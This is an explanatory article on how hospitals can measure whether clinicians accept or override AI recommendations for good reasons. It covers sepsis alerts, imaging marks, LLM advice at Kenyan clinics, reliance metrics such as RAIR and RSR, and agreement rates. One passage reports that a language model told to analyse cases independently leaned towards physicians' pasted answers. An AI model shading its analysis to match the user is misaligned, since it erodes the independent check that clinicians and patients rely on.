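# Measuring whether clinicians accept or override AI recommendations for good reasons

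## How clinicians receive AI recommendations and what they can do with them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, predictions or advice about a particular patient. Older systems follow fixed rules. For example, the American hospital studied in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* had a pop-up alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. The hospital later switched to a machine-learning system, which estimates risk from patterns in past patients' records. Other AI tools mark suspicious areas on scans or comment in writing on a diagnosis or prescription.

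In most of these uses, a clinician makes the final decision. Toro-Tobon (2026) points out in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon considers this a weak safeguard because it assumes that busy clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. A hospital could try to measure whether they can, but it would first have to infer from its records what the clinician saw and how they responded.

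### Alerts, marks and written advice

A risk alert warns that a patient may have a dangerous condition or may soon deteriorate. It usually appears without the clinician requesting it, often during other work. Clinicians accept the alert by examining or treating the patient as it proposes, and override it when they read it and judge that the patient is not at risk. They also dismiss alerts for other reasons. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent care, or concerned patients who were outside their primary team or already being evaluated for sepsis. Only the first of these is an override, and a doctor who closes an alert because the sepsis work-up has already begun more or less agrees with it.

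Imaging AI adds a mark or a score to a picture, such as a box around a lump in a mammogram or a risk category for a nodule. Clinicians can accept part of an output and override the rest, for example by keeping one AI mark and deleting another. In the breast-screening experiment *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist read each case after a first reader, either an AI or a human, and could validate, dismiss or add marks. Clinicians who override the AI may also change their own first opinion. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 assessments where it differed from their own, and in 14 of those they chose a third diagnosis.

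Written advice comes from a large language model, software that produces prose in response to text. A well-documented example is AI Consult, which Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, built on an OpenAI model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time the clinician moves on from a key field in the electronic record, the model checks the notes so far and returns a colour. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Even after a red alert, the clinician can leave the plan unchanged.

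| What the clinician sees | Accepting | Overriding | Ignoring | Never opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk alert | Examines or treats as the alert proposes | Reads it, judges the patient not at risk, holds off | Closes the pop-up without weighing it | Leaves the alert unopened in the record |
| Mark or score on an image | Reports the finding or adopts the score | Looks at the marked area and reports otherwise | Signs the report without examining the mark | Never displays the AI's marks |
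| Written advice | Settles on a plan that follows the advice | Reads it and decides on a different plan | Acknowledges the pop-up without reading it | Leaves the bell unopened, or never asks for advice |

The last three columns can look identical in the record because the plan does not change in any of them. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final output in any category was still red. Korom and colleagues note that a high rate could mean that clinicians were not seeing the alerts, were not reading them, or had read them and decided against them. The first cause calls for repairing the software, the second for changing how people work, and the third perhaps for no action.

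Partial acceptance also makes acceptance rates ambiguous. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial of AI Consult and had an expert panel review 1,000 outputs with red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The acceptance rate is therefore about 20% or about 77%, depending on whether partial acceptance counts.

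Such counts exclude outputs that nobody requests. An earlier version of AI Consult ran only when the clinician pressed a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations, so in the rest there was nothing to accept or override.

### What the clinician would have concluded alone

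A clinician's final decision may match the AI output without having been influenced by it. To tell whether the output changed the decision, we need to know the clinician's unaided judgement, which is what they concluded, or would have concluded, without seeing the output. Many systems show the output from the start, so the unaided judgement for that case cannot be recovered. The alternative is to have the clinician commit to an answer before seeing the output, then allow them to revise it.

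In the middle-ear study, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and the clinician switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those (79.2%). In the other 801 assessments, the two diagnoses matched from the start. A hospital that stored only final diagnoses could not distinguish the 395 switches from the 801 initial agreements.

Penda ran AI Consult in a hidden "shadow mode" for clinicians without access to it, logging the alerts they would have seen. At the start of the rollout, the last alert of the visit was red in 35–40% of visits in both groups. After Penda made the tool faster, coached its staff and sent them their individual rates, the figure fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. This is decent evidence that the alerts came to change behaviour across the group, but it cannot show what a particular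 clinician would have done for a particular patient without the alerts.

Having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is also supposed to protect against wrong advice, by making them think first. The evidence for this is poor. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Half the participants gave their own answer first. Their unaided accuracy held roughly steady, but their final accuracy fell with the AI's, so they were abandoning correct answers they had just given. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, they scored 52%, against 65% for participants who had seen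 the AI output from the start. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The groups were small and the last block also paired sounds with the wrong visual traces, so this gap between the groups may not replicate elsewhere.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians working on written cases scored 85% when they used a language model from the start and 82% when they answered first, a difference well within chance. Physicians with conventional resources alone scored 75%. The transcripts showed that physicians in the answer-first group pasted their answers in along with the case. The model had been instructed to analyse the case independently, but its analysis showed signs of leaning towards their answers. A clinician and an AI can therefore agree because the AI followed the clinician. On present evidence, the reason to record a clinician's first judgement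 is to help the hospital measure how clinicians use AI, rather than to improve their accuracy.

### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation while disregarding information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces both to work on automation from the 1990s. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were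 staged, and 12 of the 40 test cases carried a wrong one, so these are not rates to expect in a clinic. The opposite error is undue distrust, where someone discounts an output that deserved attention. Clinicians may habitually dismiss alerts, or their trust may collapse after a visible error even though the system is performing within its expected limits, a pattern that *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports from several studies.

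Researchers only partly understand why clinicians accept or override AI advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found two fairly consistent effects. Clinicians' attitudes to AI before they used a system predicted how readily they accepted its advice, and wrong advice lowered their performance. Experts followed the AI less often than non-experts in five of ten studies, and there was no clear relationship in the other five. Explanations from the AI improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Many designers have hoped that explanations would help people spot the AI's mistakes, but in three studies they made wrong advice more persuasive. Only one study compared showing the advice before and after the clinician's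 own assessment, and performance was better when the advice came first. Just two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI, so the review is stronger evidence of how clinicians respond to AI in experiments than of how they respond in practice.

### Finding out who was right

Judging whether an acceptance or override was mistaken requires a reference standard, the best available finding of what was true or right in the case, such as a biopsy result, later follow-up or an expert panel's verdict. This finding often comes late or never, partly because the clinician's decision determines whether anyone looks for it. If a clinician accepts an AI warning of cancer and takes a biopsy, the laboratory reports within days or weeks, but if the clinician overrides the warning and sends the patient home, there is no tissue to examine, and the truth may become known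 years later, at another hospital, or not at all. Risk alerts are also hard to judge because, when staff treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the alert may have been false.

In primary care, most patients get better whatever the clinician does, and many are hard to reach. Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, and about 61% did not respond. The later trial lost very few patients to follow-up, but treatment failed within 14 days in only about 2% of them. A patient can recover from a cold despite a needless antibiotic, so recovery does not show whether the prescription was sound.

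Hospitals and researchers therefore fall back on experts who read the notes, but those experts disagree. When two physicians independently rated the same Penda visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trial's panel rated about 92% of the red-alert outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet considered the clinician's response to the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. This result is concerning, but the low agreement between physicians is a reason to treat it as one panel's opinion.

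### A thyroid nodule

Toro-Tobon describes a case that combines these difficulties. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

If the nodule measures 18 mm, the two readings lead to opposite actions. Under EU-TIRADS, a European scoring system for thyroid nodules, a benign-looking cyst needs no biopsy at any size, while a nodule in the highest risk category needs one above 10 mm. At 8 mm, neither reading would lead to a biopsy, so the disagreement would matter much less.

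If the endocrinologist accepts the flag and it is wrong, the patient has the worry and expense of an unnecessary needle biopsy. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* also lists repeat imaging, inconclusive laboratory results and avoidable surgery among the harms of wrongly calling nodules suspicious. *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence* cites work in which up to half of biopsied nodules proved benign and some of those patients had part or all of the thyroid removed. About 95% of thyroid nodules are benign, according to *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence model for thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy*, and the growth in biopsies has not brought a proportional fall in deaths from thyroid cancer.

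If the flag is correct and the endocrinologist overrides it, a cancer goes undiagnosed and untreated for longer, and the endocrinologist may face liability for the delay. Even a correct override creates work, because the endocrinologist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing the biopsy.

A biopsy can be the right decision even if the result is benign, because the decision is a judgement about risk made before the result is known. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, had 20 doctors and medical students scan the same five patients, first alone and then with an AI tool. Three experts agreed that four of the five nodules warranted a biopsy, and only one was cancer. The researchers compared participants' biopsy recommendations with the experts' view. Participants changed their recommendation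 after seeing the AI output in 11 of 90 assessments, and in seven of those 11 they went from agreeing with the experts to disagreeing with them.

Five patients are too few to judge the tool's accuracy in general, but in this group it ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, because the operator chose the image for the AI to analyse. An endocrinologist who doubts the flag could reasonably freeze a better image and run the analysis again.

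A hospital reviewing the case has three questions to ask. The first is whether the endocrinologist's decision was appropriate, meaning that they could tell a right output from a wrong one. Formulas for reliance try to measure this ability across many cases. The second is whether an endocrinologist who agreed with the AI had looked at the nodule again or relied on the flag alone. The third is what should have happened next if the endocrinologist and the AI still disagreed, and who should have made the final decision.

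## When accepting or overriding the AI is appropriate

Clinicians rely on AI appropriately when they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice because they can tell the two apart. A clinician who accepts everything will accept all the correct advice, and one who overrides at random will catch some errors, but neither is distinguishing good advice from bad. Researchers measure this ability by comparing the clinician's judgement before the advice with the decision afterwards, and checking both against the reference standard.

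### Eight ways a case can turn out

The clinician's first judgement, the AI output and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of labelling these combinations.

About ten of the experiments took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which ignores the person's initial judgement. Under this view, following wrong advice is over-reliance, failing to follow right advice is under-reliance, and anything else is appropriate. Another ten took the appropriateness view from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which covers only cases where either the clinician or the AI, but not both, was right at the start. The remaining two took the dominance view from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner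 and colleagues, 2023), which concerns whether the AI's influence on the person helped or harmed.

| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
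| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

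Among the dominance labels, "over-reliance" means only that the person switched to the AI's answer, so a clinician who corrects an error by doing so shows "beneficial over-reliance". Cabitza and colleagues call the harmful side of this influence automation bias and the helpful side algorithm appreciation. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, found that AI had the most influence on decisions about X-rays. With MRI scans, people held to their first opinions strongly enough to undermine the AI's potential benefit.

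The views differ most when a clinician's initial answer is wrong, the AI recommends the same answer, and the clinician keeps it. Under the traditional view, this is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the AI or on their own judgement. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis and one that fails to correct an error the clinician would have made alone. Excluding these cases is fair when assessing the clinician, but the hospital still needs to know how often these shared errors occur, since an AI that confirms a mistake may also stop the clinician from looking further.

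The table works best for yes-or-no decisions. When several diagnoses are possible, a clinician can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and choose a different wrong one. All three entries are then "wrong", so the traditional label is over-reliance, even though the clinician overrode the AI. Written advice fits the table even less well. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language model outputs can be partly correct or subjective. If a model proposes the right test but the wrong drug, a reviewer has to score the two recommendations separately.

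### The formulas

The traditional view leads to two rates:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong AI outputs that the clinician accepted ÷ all wrong AI outputs
- Under-reliance rate = right AI outputs that the clinician rejected ÷ all right AI outputs

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two others, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

- RAIR = cases where the clinician moved from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right
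- RSR = cases where the clinician kept a right answer against wrong AI advice ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a clinician who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this in practice, because some AI errors are random and have no detectable pattern.

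Published rates with the same name can have different denominators. In Raees and Papangelis's list of formulas, over-reliance is the number of switches from a right answer to a wrong one, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. Under-reliance has the same denominator. Their printed formula for RSR mistakenly has the same expression in the numerator and denominator, so anyone calculating RSR should use the original formula.

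RAIR and RSR should be reported together, because anything that makes people more willing to follow the AI tends to raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations using examples led to higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to the features behind the AI's prediction, but to lower RSR than no explanation. Examples would have looked like an improvement if only RAIR had been reported.

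RAIR can rise without much change in RSR. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised RAIR from about 30% to 39%, while RSR changed little, from 72% to 69%. The gain in RAIR was only just statistically significant.

### A thousand cases

To illustrate the measures, suppose clinicians face 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and answer each one before seeing the AI output. The clinician and the AI are both right in 740 cases, only the clinician is right in 60, only the AI is right in 160, and both are wrong in 40. The clinicians alone would therefore get 800 right and the AI alone 900. Assume that clinicians keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

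Clinician A has a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 50%, so A accepts the AI's correction in 120 of the 160 cases where only the AI is right and keeps the original answer in 30 of the 60 where only A is right. Adding the 740 cases where both are right gives 890 correct answers. Clinician B, with a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 80%, gets 740 + 144 + 48 = 932 right. Clinician C always follows the AI and gets 900 right.

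| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| RSR | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Right final answers | 890 | 932 | 900 |
| Over-reliance rate (of 100 wrong AI outputs) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate (of 900 right AI outputs) | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (of 220 disagreements) | 68% | 71% | 100% |

A and B switch to the AI's answer almost equally often, but B gets 42 more cases right, so the share of switches is a poor measure of judgement. The plain agreement rate has a similar problem. The over-reliance rate is also hard to interpret. B's rate of 52% looks high mainly because it includes the 40 cases where B and the AI independently made the same mistake. A's rate is 70%, but it would be 14% (30 out of 220) under the definition that Raees and Papangelis list.

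Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. By this test only B passes. Whether a clinician beats the AI depends on what they gain by resisting its errors and what they lose by resisting its right answers. In this example, the clinician beats the AI when

RSR × 60 > (1 − RAIR) × 160.

A gains 30 cases and loses 40, while B gains 48 and loses 16.

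The weakness of this test is that its result can change even when the clinician does not. Suppose a software update corrects the AI in 55 of the 60 cases where only the clinician was right, so that the AI alone now gets 955 cases right. With the same RAIR and RSR as before, B gets 795 + 144 + 4 = 943 right and fails. B still tells right advice from wrong as well as before, but the AI now makes too few errors for B's corrections to make up for the right answers B rejects. Schemmer and colleagues allow, however, that legal or ethical requirements could justify other thresholds.

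Clinician C gets more right than A, who at least tries to weigh each output, so C's patients do better. If C cannot tell the AI's errors from its right answers, and knows that the AI is right more often, following it every time is the best policy available to C. It still isn't appropriate reliance in the sense used here, because C would accept any output. C's review adds nothing, and if the AI's accuracy dropped to 70% after a change of scanner, C's would too.

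### Judging by the result or by what the clinician could know

Whether C's policy is reasonable depends on whether we judge decisions by their results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed whichever they could expect to do better, their own judgment or the AI's. All the measures above grade by outcome.

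Fok and Weld have two objections to grading decisions by outcome. First, whether a choice was appropriate depends on what happens afterward, so going to the best doctor in the world becomes a mistake if the treatment fails. Second, one of two identical decisions can be graded appropriate and the other inappropriate. They imagine two loan applications with the same details and the same AI advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, then by this standard following the advice was appropriate for the first and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told them apart. The same would apply to two patients with indistinguishable scans, only one of whom turns out to have cancer.

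People can also score well on outcome-graded reliance and still make poor decisions. In another of their examples, two people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers are easy to check. Both accept the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise work alone. Their reliance is nearly perfect, but one gets 82% right and the other 55%, because the first is much better at the task.

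Grading a decision by its strategy means asking what the expectation is based on. For a clinician who knows only the AI's past accuracy, the best strategy is to follow whichever has the better record, the AI or the clinician, as C does. Fok and Weld accept that this can be appropriate, but point out that it can never outperform the AI alone. To do that, the clinician has to know something about the case or about the AI's pattern of errors. For instance, a clinician who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms might accept its positive findings and scrutinise its negative ones.

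In their view, an explanation can also help, but only if it lets the person check the answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a blemish outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Such clear signs of error are rare, because an explanation can be plausible when the answer is wrong or poor when the answer is right.

Strategy-graded reliance is the better standard for judging a single decision because it depends only on what the clinician could have known. But it is much harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how accurate the clinician and the AI each are on similar cases, and the clinician's own estimate may be wrong. Fok and Weld concede that people who misjudge their accuracy relative to the AI's may perform worse while following what they think is the right strategy.

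### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

A and C both lose right answers, but for different reasons, and they need different help. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate the two. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, correctly works out how likely the human and the AI are each to be right, and chooses between their answers.

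In the invented example, an ideal decision-maker who always picked the right side would get 960 cases right, missing only the 40 where both the clinician and the AI are wrong. Guo and colleagues ask how well this decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real clinician does. The gap between 960 and this second score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second score and the clinician's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

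A follows the AI in 150 of the 220 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI exactly 150 times would do so only in cases where the AI alone is right. There are 160 such cases, so it would wrongly override the AI in the other ten and score 950.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the clinician follows the AI | 150 | 156 | 220 |
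| Best possible score at that reliance level | 950 | 956 | 900 |
| Actual score | 890 | 932 | 900 |
| Right answers lost to the reliance level | 10 | 4 | 60 |
| Right answers lost to poor discrimination | 60 | 24 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the human and the AI, compared with the better of the two alone. That gain is 60 cases here, so A's discrimination loss and C's reliance loss are both 1.0.

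A already follows the AI about as often as the ideal decision-maker, who does so 160 times, so telling A to trust it more would address only a small part of the problem. A needs to learn which outputs to doubt. C always follows the AI and never chooses which cases to override, so C's zero for discrimination loss does not mean that C can tell good advice from bad.

The figure of 960 also assumes that each case contains enough information to show who is right. If nothing in the cases distinguished the AI's errors from its correct answers, even the ideal decision-maker would get only 900 right, and C's policy would be the best possible. The real ceiling for a hospital is somewhere between 900 and 960.

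Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, none of them medical, and separated how often people followed the AI from how well they chose when to follow it. This changed the explanation of what had gone wrong. In one experiment, people answered law school admission questions with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had led them to over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to following it as often as they ideally should, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. This fits the poor results of answer-first designs in medicine.

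An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants corrected it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

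### A justified override that turns out badly

In the earlier example, an endocrinologist sees a benign cyst where the AI flags an 18 mm nodule as highly suspicious. Suppose the endocrinologist freezes a clearer image, again finds the features of a cyst, and overrides the flag. Suppose also that in past disagreements over nodules like this one, 95 in 100 proved benign, but a year later this one turns out to be cancer.

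The endocrinologist's initial judgment was wrong, the AI was right, and the final decision was wrong. Grading by outcome therefore counts against the endocrinologist under all three views, and RAIR goes down. The override was appropriate when graded by strategy, because the endocrinologist was far more likely than the AI to be right. Five in 100 such overrides will miss a cancer even if all of them are well judged.

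That defence is incomplete because it treats all errors as equally bad. Guo and colleagues measure performance by payoff, so a missed cancer can count for more than an unnecessary biopsy. At a 5% chance of cancer, a biopsy is the better choice if missing a cancer is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The endocrinologist could therefore be right about nodules like this one 95% of the time and still be wrong to skip the biopsy. A reviewer needs to know what risk the endocrinologist estimated and how they weighed the two harms, and neither appears in any of the eight combinations.

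Under Guo and colleagues' framework, the verdict also depends on how one estimates the ideal decision-maker. Their simpler method treats each case as unique and its outcome as knowable, so the ideal decision-maker accepts the flag and the override counts as a loss. Their alternative groups similar cases. If overriding was the better choice for nodules of this kind, the ideal decision-maker also overrides and misses the same cancer, so the endocrinologist's override does not count as a loss. A hospital can use the alternative only if it has enough similar cases, and someone must decide which cases are similar.

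Luck can also make a poorly reasoned decision look good. An endocrinologist who dismisses the flag because the clinic is running late, and whose patient turns out to have a harmless cyst, gets full credit under every outcome-based measure. Good and bad luck partly even out over hundreds of cases, so RAIR and RSR are reasonable summaries of a clinician's record, but they are a poor way to judge a single decision.

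### What clinicians did with AI advice on ear images

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* is one of the few studies with data for applying these measures to doctors. In it, 13 clinicians diagnosed the same 100 images alone and, three months later, with AI advice, giving 1,300 pairs of diagnoses. When clinicians first disagreed with the AI, they were right in 379 of the 395 cases (95.9%) where they then accepted its answer and in 33 of the 104 (31.7%) where they rejected it.

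RAIR was about 85% and RSR about 70%. The published counts do not give exact values because there were three possible diagnoses, so a clinician could move from one wrong answer to another. With the AI's help, clinicians got 1,171 of the 1,300 right, up from 833. The AI alone would have got 1,235 right. As a group, the clinicians resemble Clinician A, because the AI helped them a great deal but they would have done better still by always following it.

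Experience made some difference. Otology professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. When they rejected it, the professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, the senior residents in 14 of 30 and the junior residents in 8 of 48. Overrides were wrong more often than right in all three groups, and most often among junior residents.

These figures make the AI look somewhat better than it is. Two otologists labelled every image, and the researchers excluded any image on which the two disagreed from both training and testing. This probably removed many of the difficult cases, where an experienced doctor might have done better than the AI. The RSR figure is especially uncertain because the AI was wrong on only five of the 100 images, so RSR is based on how 13 people responded to those five.

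In 46 cases, a clinician who had been right alone was wrong with AI advice. In 33 of these, the AI's advice was right and matched the clinician's first diagnosis, but the clinician gave a different, wrong answer three months later. The researchers attribute these 33 cases to the ordinary variation in clinicians' readings from one occasion to another. RAIR and RSR leave them out, while the traditional view classifies them as under-reliance, which seems an odd label for them.

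This explanation is plausible, but it also affects how the other figures should be read. Clinicians abandoned about 4% of the right answers they shared with the AI, apparently for reasons unrelated to it. The same tendency must have affected the cases where they first disagreed with the AI, so some apparent acceptances were probably changes of mind that would have happened anyway. Everyone also read the images alone first and with AI second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A hospital that wants to calculate RAIR and RSR would do better to record the first judgement minutes before the AI output appears, and to publish the counts for all eight combinations alongside the two ratios.

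It would still be hard to say what counts as a good score. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, mostly people recruited online, and about a third used simulated AI. Experiments with medical content often test novices too. For example, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used RAIR and RSR to study how people distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever with AI advice, but its 46 participants were members of the public. People who know little about a task have little basis for rejecting advice on it, so their scores are a poor benchmark for a radiologist or an endocrinologist.

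## What a high agreement rate shows

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the clinician's final decision matches the AI output, whether or not either was right. A hospital can calculate it from its own records on the day of the decision, without a biopsy, follow-up or expert panel. A high rate alone does not show that the tool is safe or that clinicians are using it attentively.

People cited a high agreement rate as evidence that IBM's Watson for Oncology was useful. IBM developed this early system for suggesting cancer treatments with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Fierce Biotech reported a comparison in which Watson and a hospital's specialists chose the same treatment in 90% of 638 breast cancer cases. Andrew Norden, an executive at IBM's Watson Health, said the comparison was not meant to prove either side right or wrong, but that the 90% figure validated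 the system as useful.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Clinicians' decisions match the AI output in nearly all cases.
2. Clinicians reach those decisions by their own judgement, so they would reject a wrong output.
3. When two separate judgements match, they are usually right.
4. A tool whose outputs are usually right is safe.

The agreement rate can be high when any of the last three is false, and even the first depends on what counts as a match.

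### What counts as a match

In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) reported 93% final agreement across 638 cases from a cancer centre in Bengaluru, India. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and the researchers counted a match if the specialists' choice was in either of the first two groups. The specialists had made their decisions between 2014 and 2016, and Watson processed all the cases in 2016. The specialists then reconsidered every case in which they and Watson had differed, to allow for new treatments and guidelines.

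Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, objected that having the specialists reconsider only the cases where their choice had not matched Watson's could only raise the agreement rate. They might also have changed their minds about some of the cases that already matched. Before this second look, the rate was 73%, or 46% counting only Watson's "recommended" treatments. Coiera also pointed out that the paper did not report how many treatments Watson listed "for consideration", and a longer list makes a match more likely.

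The definition of agreement made a similar difference elsewhere. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies from India, China and South Korea and found 81.5% agreement when "for consideration" counted as agreement and 52.7% when it did not. Some disagreements had little to do with medical judgement. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese review in which cost was the main reason for departing from Watson's advice.

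### Four sources of agreement

Suppose an AI flags a thyroid nodule as suspicious and the endocrinologist orders a biopsy. The hospital's records would contain the same agreement whether both had read the image correctly or the same misleading feature had led both to the same error. They would also contain the same agreement if the endocrinologist had thought the nodule benign and changed their mind because of the flag, or had ordered the biopsy without looking at the image again.

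Changing a clinician's mind can be good, since an AI that never changed a decision would be of little use. But the agreement rate counts good and bad changes alike. For example, in the 1,000 invented yes-or-no cases from the previous section, the clinicians' answers matched the AI's in 780 cases before they saw its output. The rest of the agreement came from clinicians switching to the AI's answer.

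| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right from the start | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| Both wrong from the start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 120 | 144 | 160 |
| Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Agreement rate | 93.0% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Right final answers | 89.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |

A and B differ by only 0.6 points in agreement but by 4.2 points in accuracy. C, who always follows the AI, has a perfect agreement rate but gets fewer cases right than B.

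If an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, a clinician who agrees with it 93% of the time could be right on anywhere from 83% to 97% of them, depending on how many of the clinician's overrides are right. Clinician A is right in 30 of 70 overrides, and clinician B in 48 of 64.

The agreement rate alone also can't establish that the tool is safe or that clinicians are attentive, because the argument is circular. Agreement is evidence that the tool is safe only if clinicians were attentive, but a hospital can't infer attentiveness from agreement unless it already knows the tool was right.

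### Correcting for chance

Agreement can also be high because one answer is much more common than the other. If an AI marks every scan as clear in a population where one person in 100 has cancer, a radiologist who never makes a mistake will agree with it 99% of the time, even though the AI has found no cancers.

Researchers often deal with this problem by reporting Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

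kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each gave each answer as often as it does now, but independently of the other. In the useless AI example, chance agreement is also 99%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

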